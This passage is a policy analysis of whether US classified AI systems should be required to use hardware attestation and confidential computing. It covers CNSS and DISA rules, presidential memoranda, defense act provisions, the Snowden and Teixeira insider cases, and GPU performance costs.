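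At moderate and high levels, CNSS requires devices to authenticate each other cryptographically before they connect (control IA-3(1)). An ordinary device certificate identifies the server but not the software running on it, so an altered server could still pass unless the agency had tied the certificate's key to the approved boot measurements. The baselines permit this but don't require it. Some agencies may do it, and it is a good way to meet several controls at once.

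Even an agency that selected IA-3(4) would still have to write its own requirements if it wanted an AI server to prove its state with a hardware key before receiving model weights. NIST describes device attestation in general terms and mentions a cryptographic hash of the device as one way to do it. It does not require the signing key to be in a chip or the software to run in a trusted execution environment. It also treats attestation as a way to identify a device, rather than as a condition for receiving a particular file.

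#### Isolation, installation and supply

The baselines require ordinary process isolation at every level, which an operating system can provide. They omit the two controls that require hardware-enforced separation, SC-39(1) and SC-49. CNSS marks both as useful to an agency that wants more assurance or resilience than the baseline gives, but it does not mark IA-3(4) this way.

The encryption rules have a similar gap. CNSS requires agencies to encrypt information in transit and at rest, but the NIST catalog has no separate control for encrypting data in use. The closest controls are those for hardware separation. A classified AI server can therefore meet the baseline while the weights and the users' prompts are readable in its memory.

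Some selected controls cover part of what attestation would check, but earlier. At high integrity, which applies to IL6, CNSS requires agencies to authenticate software and firmware cryptographically before installing it, if the supplier makes that possible. It also requires agencies to run a program to protect components against tampering. CNSS does not select SR-4(3), which asks an agency to validate that a component is genuine and unaltered, a check that NVIDIA's certificate chain could help with.

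#### The classified overlay and tailoring

The baselines are a starting point. CNSS deliberately left the handling of classified information out of them and put it in the overlay that DISA applies at IL6. That overlay could add IA-3(4), so a Secret system might have to meet it even though the baselines omit it.

An agency then tailors the result to its own system. It can remove a control that addresses no real risk, or substitute another safeguard, but it cannot drop a control just because it lacks the money or equipment to comply. It must record such a gap so that senior officials can decide how to handle the risk. The agency can also add controls, and the authorizing official approves the final plan. An authorizing official who wanted device attestation on a classified AI system could ask for IA-3(4) under current policy.

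### The requirement to buy TPM chips

DoD Instruction 8500.01, the Department of War's general cybersecurity instruction from 2014, requires new computers to contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a piece of attestation hardware, if DISA's technical guides call for one and the technology is available. The instruction covers servers, laptops and phones. A component that buys equipment without a TPM when one is available has to justify the choice in writing to its authorizing official.

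Because of this purchasing rule, many of the department's servers could probably produce a TPM quote, but the rule does not require anyone to collect the quotes, compare them with reference values or withhold a key when they do not match. The department could therefore introduce checks on how its servers boot fairly cheaply, but protecting weights in use would take different hardware features.

### NSPM-12 and the status of NIST publications

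President Trump changed the legal basis for these rules on 12 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinded the 1990 directive under which CNSS had issued its baselines and re-established the committee with clearer powers. Its members are the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), each acting through a deputy or chief information officer. Agencies that own or operate national security systems must comply with the committee's directives and "complementary standards".

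The memorandum does not cancel the 2022 baselines. It allows CNSS to issue complementary standards that adapt NIST's baselines for national security systems, which is what CNSSI 1253 already does. It also orders CNSS to review all its policies, directives and instructions, which implies that they continue until the committee changes them. The review was due by 10 September 2026, and CNSS then has 90 days to withdraw or revise the documents it identified. If it finished the review on the due date, that period ends on 9 December, so the selection of controls could change soon.

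National security systems must provide at least as much protection as NIST's standards unless CNSS decides otherwise, and CNSS's own policy governs commercial cryptography. This raises the question of whether NIST's design for releasing a model's key after attestation, published in a draft report by Bartock and colleagues, now applies to classified systems.

The memorandum does not define "standard", but the term almost certainly does not cover NIST interagency reports such as the one by Bartock and colleagues. These reports usually describe research or worked examples. NIST's Federal Information Processing Standards are standards in the strict sense, while its Special Publications, including the 800-53 catalog, are mostly guidelines.

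On a narrow reading, only the first kind counts. A broader reading is plausible because the memorandum also refers to "NIST-prescribed baselines", and NIST publishes its control baselines as a Special Publication. Even that reading would not cover an initial public draft of a report that demonstrates one possible design.

The broader reading would not make device attestation compulsory either. IA-3(4) is in NIST's catalog but in none of its baselines, and a catalog control is optional until someone selects it. A requirement for attestation would have to come from CNSS, another authority, or an official tailoring the controls for a particular system.

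CNSS can now impose an attestation requirement through a standard for all national security systems, or through a directive to a particular agency in response to a known or reasonably suspected threat. The NSA director, as National Manager for these systems, can issue an emergency directive when a threat is substantial or when intelligence shows that an adversary intends to attack them. If someone showed that attackers were altering the firmware of AI servers, for example, an order to verify that firmware could arrive much faster than a revised baseline.

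NSPM-12 also gave CNSS two cloud tasks, both due on 10 September. The first was to identify revisions to its cloud security policy. The second was to report on cloud services for civilian agencies at Secret, Top Secret, compartmented and special access levels, with recommended secure configurations for each. That report could provide the kind of guidance missing from DISA's guide, but it is for civilian agencies, and recommended configurations are not automatically binding.

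The powers have limits at the highest levels. A separate task to collect recommended settings from cloud providers excludes those that support compartmented intelligence missions. The committee must negotiate with the CIA over the commercial cloud services it provides to other agencies. The President also ordered that carrying out the memorandum should not impede intelligence or military activities. A CNSS rule on attestation might therefore apply quickly to a Secret network and more slowly, or with exceptions, to an intelligence cloud.

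### The AI security tasks in NSPM-11

A week earlier, on 5 June 2026, the President had issued a separate memorandum on AI, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave officials 90 days for some tasks and 120 for others. The following tasks are the closest to attestation.

| Task | Responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | CNSS and the OMB director | 3 September 2026 |
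| Classified annex on sensitive national security issues | Not named | 3 September 2026 |
| Roadmap for advanced computing, including AI facilities with "high security requirements" | The President's science and technology adviser and the OMB director | 3 September 2026 |
| Joint strategy for AI risk, with baseline AI security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of War and NSA director | 3 October 2026 |
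| Standard test methods, including for high-security AI systems | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 |

The baseline security practices are the most likely place for an attestation requirement, because they are meant for the whole national security enterprise. The memorandum defines AI security as protection "across the AI technology stack", and it defines that stack to include chips, servers and accelerators (which include GPUs). Under their instructions, officials could include hardware attestation, or they could leave it out and concentrate on access controls, monitoring and testing.

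The test methods must cover "conformity verification and sustainment of high-security AI systems". This could mean checking that a deployed system still matches the approved one, which attestation could do for its firmware and software, but it could equally mean periodic inspection or repeated testing of the model's behaviour. Because the memorandum does not define the phrase, it is weak evidence that attestation will be required.

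Both deadlines have passed, but a rule may not exist, and if one does, it may not be public. White House officials review both the baseline practices and the test methods before publication, and the test methods are to be published only "where appropriate". The annex is classified by design. Some networks could therefore have an attestation requirement that does not appear in any public document.

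However, the same memorandum also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI and to update their purchasing to bring in the newest models quickly, from several vendors. A rule requiring new reference values for every vendor's software and every update would have to be compatible with those instructions. A separate clause, on preventing suppliers from disabling or changing AI systems without the government's approval, provides a reason for attestation.

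### The defense act for fiscal year 2026

Congress asked for AI security rules before either memorandum was issued, in the annual defense authorization act that became law on 18 December 2025. Two sections of the act are relevant here.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (US Congress, 2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address threats including model tampering, model extraction, data leaks and supply chain attacks. It must also include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that protect AI systems against corruption and unauthorized manipulation.

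These aims overlap with attestation, particularly on tampering, but leave the method open. For example, the department could check a model's integrity by verifying a digital signature when it loads the file, without requiring any proof about the server's hardware. Attestation cannot address other threats on the list, such as prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads), because an approved model on an approved server is still vulnerable to them.

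Section 1512 also required a report to the armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in the department's current protection and analyse commercial products for AI security, including "runtime capabilities". Confidential computing would fit that analysis, though Congress did not name it.

The second provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (US Congress, 2025), requires the department to develop a cybersecurity and physical security framework for the AI it acquires, and then to make contractors follow it by amending the defense purchasing rules or taking similar action. The provision covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, and it counts model weights as part of the technology to protect. The risks it lists include insiders, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft.

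Congress wanted security in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. For the most capable AI systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems. This could be a large change for an AI company's own unclassified servers. It would not by itself require attestation, because the public baselines for national security systems do not include it.

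The department also has to weigh the costs of extra security, and Congress specifically told it to consider how much that security would slow the development and deployment of AI. A proposal for attestation under section 1513 would therefore need some estimate of the delay and expense as well as the security benefit.

The act set no deadline for finishing the section 1513 framework. It required only an update to the defense committees by 16 June 2026, the same deadline as the section 1512 policy. Neither section requires the department to publish what it sends to Congress. Congress passes a new defense authorization act almost every year, so it can amend these provisions or add a direct requirement.

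### How officials could require attestation now

DISA could make attestation a general requirement at IL6 without a new law by adding it to the cloud guide, where changes take effect on publication. Under the current rules, services that already have an authorization get 30 days to submit a plan for meeting a change and must comply by their next annual assessment at the latest. If DISA kept to that timetable, existing Secret clouds would have to meet the requirement within about a year.

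The requirement would also have to fit the existing rules on patching. DISA expects providers to deal with high and critical security findings within 30 days and moderate ones within 90. Whoever runs the verifier would need new reference values for each update on a similar schedule. If those values arrived late, servers that the provider had patched on time could fail attestation.

A single program could move faster by putting the requirement in its contract or security plan. DISA already expects mission owners to specify in their contracts any safeguards they need beyond the provisional authorization. For an AI system, the program could list the required hardware evidence, the approved software and the model's hash, and state that its key service will not release keys to any server that does not match.

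Some programs may have done this already. The contracts under the May 2026 agreements could include such terms, but the department's announcement does not mention attestation, and the public rules do not require it. Press reports that treat attestation as a condition of those agreements therefore rest on inference, perhaps from the security features the companies sell.

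## The case for requiring attestation

Supporters of attestation argue that an air gap protects a classified AI server from attackers on the internet but not from the people who run it. On an ordinary server, an administrator, or anyone who has stolen the administrator's credentials, can read whatever is in memory.

The fullest public statement of this argument is a commentary by Anand Kashyap that Federal News Network published in August 2026. Kashyap is the chief executive and co-founder of Fortanix, which sells confidential computing and key management software, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. But some of the premises also appear in government guidance.

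### The administrator inside the air gap

Kashyap's worst case is an administrator who uses authorized access to read the data a model is processing, its internal computations and the output it has just produced. An intruder with a stolen credential could see the same things. Neither would have to defeat a firewall or install malware. Kashyap argues that administrators are supposed to be able to inspect their systems, and on most servers this includes being able to read data in use.

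Virtualization software often lets an administrator save a running virtual machine's memory to a file, called a snapshot, as an ordinary part of making backups or tracing faults. If the virtual machine was serving an AI model, the snapshot could contain readable prompts and documents. Weights on a GPU would be harder to extract, but they usually pass through main memory before reaching the GPU.

Kashyap accepts that air gaps and physical security are necessary but argues that they are insufficient. A company might treat the remaining exposure as one risk among many, but he writes that it "should be disqualifying" for an agency handling classified work. Although he does not draft a rule, an agency that took this literally would have to refuse to run classified AI on servers whose administrators can read the memory.

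### Why AI raises the stakes

Classified servers held valuable information long before they ran AI models, so supporters of requiring attestation have to explain why AI servers should be treated differently. They give two reasons.

One reason to require attestation is that an AI server gathers material from many places. The War Department expects the models on its classified networks to "streamline data synthesis", and a model that combines reports from several offices needs those reports in memory together. More than 1.3 million people used the department's unclassified portal, GenAI.mil, in its first five months, and they generated tens of millions of prompts. A classified service with a small fraction of that use would still put questions from many offices within reach of a few administrators. The questions themselves can be sensitive because they show what a commander or an analyst is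 thinking about.

The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) also warns of the "large aggregation of data" in AI systems. The warning appears in its advice on retiring a system, where it tells organizations to account for a model's weights as well as its data.

The other reason to require attestation is to protect the model's weights. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with the FBI, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and allied governments, calls them "a particularly critical component to protect". Training them takes a great deal of computing power, data and research, and a thief who copies them gets the benefit of all three. *Fortanix Confidential AI for Air-Gapped Defense AI* (Shaik, 2026), a product announcement, adds that a model trained further on classified material contains some of that sensitive knowledge, so stealing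 the model could also disclose secrets.

The point about weights is the stronger of the two. Databases and shared drives already hold far more material than a server has in memory at any moment, and an insider who wants documents will usually find it easier to copy the files. But if the agency encrypts the stored weights and controls the key properly, the running server has the only usable copy.

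### What a requirement would add

Attestation brings three gains, though supporters tend to present it as a single improvement. Each gain depends on different technology, so an agency could get one without the others.

#### Withholding secrets from an unapproved server

Even without confidential computing, key release keeps the model and data from a server in an unapproved state, including an extra machine someone has brought in.

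Requiring attestation could also limit what an insider can do with a stolen model. Administrators of AI servers have good reasons to move very large files, so network monitoring might miss a theft of the weights. A missed theft does less harm if the thief has only the encrypted file. Ordinary encryption provides part of this protection. Attestation adds a check on the machine requesting the key, which makes it harder for an administrator to get the key by starting a modified copy of the server.

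#### Keeping administrators out of memory

Kashyap most emphasizes the benefit of excluding administrators, which the trusted execution environment provides. To achieve this, a policy would have to require confidential computing on both the CPU and the GPUs, because a signed record of the boot process does not protect memory.

Kashyap states without qualification that the hardware will not grant this access to anyone, including the infrastructure's operators. In their NIST draft, Bartock and colleagues more carefully describe a significantly lower risk from privileged software if the platform is patched and attestation has verified its configuration. Their wording is the safer basis for a policy, because these environments do turn out to have flaws and an unpatched server may not keep its administrator out.

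The protection also fails against an administrator who can log in to the confidential virtual machine itself, as Schambach and colleagues pointed out. Prompts and answers leave the protected memory because users need to see them and the system may log them. An administrator who cannot read the server's memory might still find prompts in the logs, unless the agency has encrypted the logs and kept the key from that administrator.

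#### Evidence for the authorizing official

Finally, attestation helps the official who has to accept the system's risk. According to Kashyap, agencies usually demonstrate their controls with documents and periodic audits, while attestation produces a signed record of what was running when the server processed sensitive data. He considers that record a much stronger basis for authorizing the system.

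Under the Department of Defense guide, the infrastructure that hosts a model needs its own authority to operate, but the model does not. The official receives the results of the model's cybersecurity assessment in the infrastructure's package, along with vulnerability scans, test results and, where applicable, a list of the model's software components. After deployment, the security team keeps scanning the system and reviews its controls at least once a year. Kashyap's comparison with a policy document is somewhat unfair to current practice, because these checks are more than paperwork.

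Attestation would still improve on scanning in one respect. A scanner usually runs on the system it is checking, so an intruder who boots an altered operating system may be able to make the scanner report no problems, but cannot make the chip sign the approved boot measurements.

An auditor might ask in November which model answered a query in March. If the service had kept its attestation results, they could show the software image and firmware version that the server had attested to at the time. If the loader had also hashed the weights, the record would identify the model. This would help the department because, under its guide, adding a model to an authorized system does not typically require a new authorization, so a server's software and models could change several times under the original one.

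Kashyap also calls the record "continuously generated", which is true only if the verifier repeatedly requests new reports. Even then, the reports might not reveal an intruder who took over an approved program after startup.

The record also covers only a small part of what the official has to judge. It doesn't show whether staff have the right clearances, the building is secure or users see only what they need. It could probably replace some of the evidence about configuration and supplement the rest. The department wants some systems to move to continuous authorization, which depends partly on constant monitoring. It is still working out the criteria for AI. Attestation results would be a natural input to continuous authorization, though the guide's discussion of it does not mention them.

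### Who supports attestation, and what they recommend

Companies that would gain from a requirement make the most direct arguments for attestation. Fortanix announced its product for air-gapped defense networks in July 2026, about a month before Kashyap's commentary appeared. In the announcement, Shaik uses much the same reasoning as the commentary, including the claim that an air gap is necessary but not sufficient, and presents the product as the answer.

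Chip makers also have a commercial interest in attestation. AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026) recommends that agencies identify workloads with sensitive or classified data, assess how insiders could misuse them, and try confidential virtual machines. AMD describes policies that treat hosts, networks and administrators as untrusted, and suggests that attestation logs can help show compliance. It does not call for a mandate, and it acknowledges in the small print that no product can be completely secure. Intel's interest is less visible. One of the NIST draft's three authors works at Intel, and the demonstration uses Intel's processors, verifier and key broker, though the draft describes its design as only one possible approach.

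In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI argued for extending this kind of protection to the processors that run AI. It wanted GPUs to have cryptographic identities so that developers could encrypt model weights for specific authorized chips. OpenAI would benefit because it owns model weights, and it has since agreed to put its models on the department's classified networks. The essay discussed AI infrastructure in general and did not propose a rule for government systems.

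NSA's public guidance from 2024 recommended encrypting the weights, storing the keys in a hardware security module (a device built to protect keys), isolating the storage that holds the weights, and requiring two people to act together for access. But its passage on protecting weights does not mention attestation.

Guidance on AI data from May 2025 recommends hardware-based secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The concern is that an attacker who controls the infrastructure could change how an AI system interprets its data. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages owners of national security systems, among others, to adopt the recommendations. The guidance is the clearest sign that US security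 agencies consider the technology suitable for such systems, but following it is voluntary.

Independent researchers have been more descriptive. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of its AI security guide, explains that secure enclaves can protect data even if the operating system is compromised, and lists products from AMD, Intel and others. It sets no requirement for classified systems. It also repeats one company's description of hardware enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access, so it is not wholly independent of vendors' claims.

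Together, these sources give good support to the view that data in use needs protection and that attestation can help. There is much less support for requiring attestation on classified networks, and it comes mainly from Kashyap.

### Edward Snowden

The argument assumes that trusted insiders sometimes abuse their access. The best-known example is Edward Snowden, a contract systems administrator at the NSA in Hawaii. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he removed about 1.5 million classified documents from the agency's networks before he left for Hong Kong in May 2013.

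The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* called the review one-sided and contemptuous of fact, though its writer had read only the public summary. Committee staff did not interview Snowden and relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with his co-workers. The review's account of his methods is probably more reliable than its judgements about his character because the account draws on the NSA's reconstruction, but parts of it are redacted.

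According to the House Intelligence Committee, none of Snowden's methods required advanced computer skills. He began in July 2012 with two bulk download tools, wget and DownThemAll, which were on the network for administrators. He wrote simple scripts to list internal web pages and then copied everything on them. He later used his administrator privileges to search colleagues' network drives, and persuaded several co-workers to give him their credentials so he could reach information he couldn't access himself. His job involved moving large amounts of data between servers, so the copying did not set off any alerts.

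He got the files out by exploiting a loophole in a type of workstation that ran a virtual desktop on an ordinary computer. These workstations were common in the office, and he needed no special approval to get one. When he changed jobs in 2013, his new desk didn't have one, so he drove back to his old building after hours to use the one there.

Attestation would have done little to stop any of this. The web servers could have passed every check and still sent their pages to an authorized user. Borrowed credentials would have worked too, because attestation identifies machines and their software but not the person at the keyboard. The workstation was a standard model in a standard configuration, so its measurements would presumably have matched the approved ones. The NSA apparently did not know about the loophole, so its reference values would probably not have excluded it.

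The search of colleagues' drives is closer to the problem Kashyap describes, since Snowden used an administrator's powers to read other people's data. Encryption could have prevented it if the NSA had kept the keys away from administrators. Attestation might have helped guard those keys, but the essential step would have been deciding that administrators should be able to run a system without being able to read its contents.

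An administrator with similar motives on a classified AI server today would have more to gain from reading memory, and confidential computing would make that much harder. But it would not stop the administrator from using a borrowed account to have the model summarize every document that account could access, which might be a faster way to find secrets than downloading web pages.

#### The repairs after Snowden

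The aftermath of the theft arguably helps the case for attestation more than the theft itself does. After the disclosures, the NSA began 40 initiatives to secure its networks. In an August 2016 audit, the Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of them that dealt with privileged access.

| Initiative | Finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Create a new model for system administration | Effective |
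| Count the system administrators | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly in place |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly in place |
| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of people authorized to transfer data to removable media | Not effective |

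Auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The House Intelligence Committee reported in its published highlights that the CIA had not yet required users of its main systems, including privileged users, to provide a physical token or other proof of identity beyond a password. Without that requirement, stolen credentials are more useful to an intruder.

These findings are ten years old, and the agencies may have fixed the problems. Still, they show that an organization with strong reasons to control its administrators struggled to do so for three years. A supporter of attestation can reasonably argue that memory encryption reduces the damage when such controls fail, because it works the same way however many administrators there are. But the same organization would have to write the reference values, maintain the key policy and control the exceptions,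 and it could fall behind on those too.

### Jack Teixeira

Attestation could have done even less in the case of Jack Teixeira, a junior airman who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He had a Top Secret clearance and posted classified material to groups on Discord, an online chat service, until his arrest in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a 15-year prison sentence.

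The Air Force Inspector General's report, released in December 2023, describes failures of supervision. Teixeira's job gave him access to a Top Secret network, and he used it to read intelligence he did not need for his work. Some of his superiors saw him taking notes on classified material and told him to stop, but they did not fully report what they knew to security officials. Night-shift staff could be alone for hours, and nobody monitored what they printed.

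According to an FBI affidavit filed with the charges, a member of the chat group said that Teixeira first typed out the text of documents, then took documents home and photographed them because he worried about being caught typing them out at work.

Attestation would have blocked none of these actions. Every server and workstation could have been running the approved software while he read the screen. Restrictions on what he could open, checks on printing and a prompt report from his supervisors would have been more relevant. The Inspector General concluded that a prompt report would probably have shortened the leak by several months.

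The public versions of the two official accounts do not describe anyone reading a server's memory, so the cases are weaker evidence for a requirement, even though they are natural examples of the insider threat. Supporters could answer that neither man needed to read memory because the documents were easier to reach, and that insiders will turn to memory as agencies protect stored files better. This is plausible for model weights but less convincing for documents, because users will always need to open them.

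### Altered machines and authorized misuse

Attestation is better suited to attacks in which someone changes the machine. An attacker might replace a server's boot firmware with a version that copies data, or alter its software between the factory and the data center. The Department of Defense guide lists compromised hardware among the threats in acquiring AI systems. An air gap gives limited protection because the server may arrive with the altered code already in it, and a clearance check on the administrators would not find it.

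Measurement can reveal this kind of change, and the key service can then withhold the key. The check is automatic and can run at every start, whereas an inspector would have to examine each server by hand.

Attestation does not detect every kind of tampering. An extra chip that intercepts signals on the wiring does not change any firmware hash. A supplier that approves malicious code, knowingly or not, also supplies the reference value that lets the code pass. Measurement may also fail to expose a compromised root of trust.

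Misuse by an authorized person does not produce a hash mismatch. If an analyst asks an approved model about a compartment that the system has wrongly opened to everyone, the hashes are all correct. Agencies have to address such misuse through access rules, logs that someone reads, limits on copying and printing, and two-person control for the most sensitive actions. They could require attestation alongside those measures, but an agency that cut them to fund it would be more exposed to leaks by insiders like Snowden or Teixeira.

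## The case that isolation, clearances and accreditation are enough

An opponent of an attestation requirement may accept that administrators can read a server's memory and still doubt that a classified network needs new hardware checks. The government has cleared those administrators and can prosecute them. A company that rents a server in a commercial cloud cannot vet or prosecute the cloud's staff.

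Nobody in government appears to have published this argument in full as an answer to supporters of attestation. The IL6 rules are consistent with it, though, because they rely on dedicated machines, approved buildings and cleared staff and do not require encrypted memory. The department's leaders have also argued in writing that slow approvals are themselves a danger.

### A technology for shared clouds

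Engineers developed confidential computing largely for customers who run software on somebody else's machines. Asad and Grunseid describe the problem this way, and they list three parties who might read a customer's data: whoever controls the host software, another tenant, and someone with physical access.

A classified network already deals with many of the threats on that list by restricting who shares the servers, enters the building and runs the machines. The remaining threats are a cleared insider and an intruder using an insider's credentials, and agencies have access rules, logs and two-person controls for both. Since neither Snowden nor Teixeira is known to have read a server's memory, an authorizing official could reasonably spend any additional money on monitoring downloads and printing rather than on hardware attestation.

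Supporters of attestation have two good replies. First, the existing safeguards depend on people applying them consistently, which the NSA found difficult even after Snowden. Second, confidential computing is no longer only for shared clouds. NVIDIA now publishes a reference design for AI companies that want to run proprietary models on machines their customers control. In that design, the customer owns the hardware and the protection is for the model's developer. The same arrangement exists on a classified network when a company supplies the weights, although this is more a reason for the company to ask for protection in its contract than for the government to impose a rule.

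The argument that isolation, clearances and accreditation are enough is stronger against memory encryption than against checking how a server booted, because clearances and guards do very little to help detect firmware that someone altered before delivery.

### A new way for a mission system to fail

If a certificate lapses or a reference value arrives late, attestation will fail and the key service will withhold the model from a server that has nothing wrong with it. During an operation, that could do more harm than the attack attestation was meant to stop. The technology doesn't make up for this by improving reliability elsewhere. Schambach and colleagues exclude denial of service from the attacks they defend against, because anyone who controls the infrastructure can cause it trivially.

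Confidential mode can also fail in its own ways. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) of Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, tested it on a server with eight NVIDIA B300 (Blackwell) GPUs. A bug in the host software that manages the links between GPUs stopped them from running a workload across all eight. Out-of-date settings in the same software produced misleading errors inside the virtual machine. To use a single GPU, they had to turn off its NVLink connection, because a start-up check otherwise failed. These were early tests on new hardware, and NVIDIA may since have fixed some of the faults, but an agency that adopts new hardware quickly should expect similar ones.

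Supporters of attestation can answer that the check runs only occasionally. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up, so a server that is already running would normally keep going when a certificate lapses. But the lapse could block a restart, and operators restart servers after a crash or when they move to a backup site, which is when they most need the servers to work.

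An agency can reduce this risk by approving reference values before it distributes an update, updating servers in batches, and keeping some on the previous approved version. It could also let two officials release a key by hand in an emergency. An insider could exploit manual release, but it requires a second person and leaves a record.

### The push to field models quickly

Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the department's AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) tells its AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The department also plans to offer leading models to its three million staff "at all classification levels".

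The memorandum states that "speed wins" and lists authorizations to operate among the "blockers" officials must remove. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. If DISA added attestation to its cloud guide, the board could presumably waive that requirement. A binding CNSS directive would probably be harder to set aside, because the committee's powers come from the President, but the memorandum does not discuss that case.

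Past deployments have taken much longer than the department now wants. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts the 30-day target with the 18 months Microsoft took to bring GPT-4 to its Top Secret cloud. Unclassified services can also be delayed. In mid-June, Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* that ChatGPT was expected in early July. It arrived on 31 August, after what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, described as months of security testing.

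Delays do more harm when demand is high. Graham (2026) reported in September that GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week, and quoted the Pentagon's top AI officer as saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The officer was responding to calls to slow AI development, not to proposals for attestation, but an opponent of new security requirements could similarly argue that waiting has risks.

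The delays are weak evidence against attestation, however, because they occurred without any public requirement for it. Most of the time attestation adds would go into deciding which measurements to approve, not into the automated check. If a vendor supplies new weights for software the agency already uses, the agency needs to approve one new hash. Newer hardware or an unusual model can require a different version of the serving software, and then the agency also has to approve a new software image. Yin and Wang ran into this when their existing version would not run on the B300.

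An agency could have its build system calculate the new hashes automatically and send them for approval with the security test results. Meeting the 30-day target would then depend mainly on the testing, as it does now. The strategy could accommodate this, since it includes plans for technical standards for new secure data centers and for offices to accept one another's authorizations quickly. A signed record of what a server is running could help a second office confirm that it has the system the first office approved.

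### Memory that defenders cannot read

Security staff sometimes inspect a virtual machine from outside, using software on the host to read its memory and look for hidden programs or injected code. An intruder inside the virtual machine has difficulty interfering because the inspection runs on the host. After an attack, investigators may save the memory to a file and search it for tools that the intruder never wrote to disk.

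Confidential computing blocks both practices when they rely on the host, and Schambach and colleagues' EnclaveX system also blocks memory dumps from inside the virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid found that, in confidential mode, NVIDIA's profiling tool turns off its GPU tracing and the usual GPU timers become unreliable. Both changes are deliberate, because detailed traces and timings could leak protected data. These protections hide the activity of an intruder who gets inside the protected area just as they hide that of legitimate users.

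The usual answer is to run the monitoring inside the protected area. An agency can put a detection program in the approved software image, so that attestation confirms it was part of the software that started, and have it send alerts to a separate machine. The agency can still monitor network traffic from outside the protected area, and Asad and Grunseid were still able to trace programs' requests to the operating system. For investigations, the image could include a program that captures memory and encrypts the result with a key that only incident responders hold.

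Running a detection program inside the virtual machine recovers much of the lost visibility, but an intruder who takes full control of the virtual machine might disable the program or feed it false information. Inspection from the host is partly meant to catch that kind of intruder. It relies on the same access to memory that the host's administrators have, so an agency that denies them this access also loses the inspection. That is a real loss for an agency that already relies on host inspection, but a small one if the agency has never used it.

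### How much performance confidential computing costs

Companies usually express the cost of confidential computing as a percentage, which an agency can convert into extra hardware. If protection removes a share *o* of each accelerator's throughput, each one does 1 − *o* of its former work. A fleet of *N* accelerators must therefore grow to:

N / (1 − o)

At a loss of 20%, an agency with 100 accelerators would need 125 to do the same work, not 120. Some studies instead report how much faster the unprotected system is than the protected one. That figure already equals the extra hardware needed, so applying the formula to it would overstate how much is needed.

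#### Results on eight B200 GPUs

Asad and Grunseid published the most detailed Blackwell results. They work at Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting low figures, but they report high ones too. Their server had two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. In each comparison they kept the disks, model and GPUs the same and changed only the GPU's confidential mode and whether the virtual machine ran under Intel's TDX.

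The table gives output in tokens per second. These tokens are the words and word fragments a model produces, not the signed tokens used in attestation.

| Model and setup | Requests at once | Protection off | Protection on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B, one GPU, overlap off | 16 | 1,195 | 1,161 | 2.8% |
| | 32 | 1,930 | 1,884 | 2.4% |
| | 64 | 2,637 | 2,592 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, one GPU, standard software | 16 | 3,828 | 2,513 | 34.4% |
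| | 32 | 6,931 | 4,534 | 34.6% |
| | 64 | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight GPUs, modified software | 1 | 173 | 177 | None |
| | 8 | 892 | 896 | None |
| | 16 | 1,703 | 1,644 | 3.4% |
| | 32 | 2,572 | 2,449 | 4.8% |
| | 64 | 4,170 | 3,943 | 5.4% |
| | 128 | 6,042 | 5,717 | 5.4% |

Latency followed the same pattern. With 64 requests at once, the average time between Nemotron's tokens rose from 21.8 to 22.2 milliseconds, and the wait for the first token rose from 1,421 to 1,454 milliseconds. For Qwen3-8B, the time between tokens rose from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds, and the wait for the first token rose from 259 to 409 milliseconds.

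Most of the difference between those two models comes from overlap, in which serving software prepares the next step while the GPU is still returning the result of the last one. Serving software normally works this way, but in confidential mode it has to wait for that transfer to finish, and the GPU sits idle. Nemotron's design prevents overlap even without confidential mode, so it lost little. When Asad and Grunseid moved the waiting to a separate part of the program, another model, Qwen2.5-72B, lost less than 1% on one GPU with up to 32 requests at once. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

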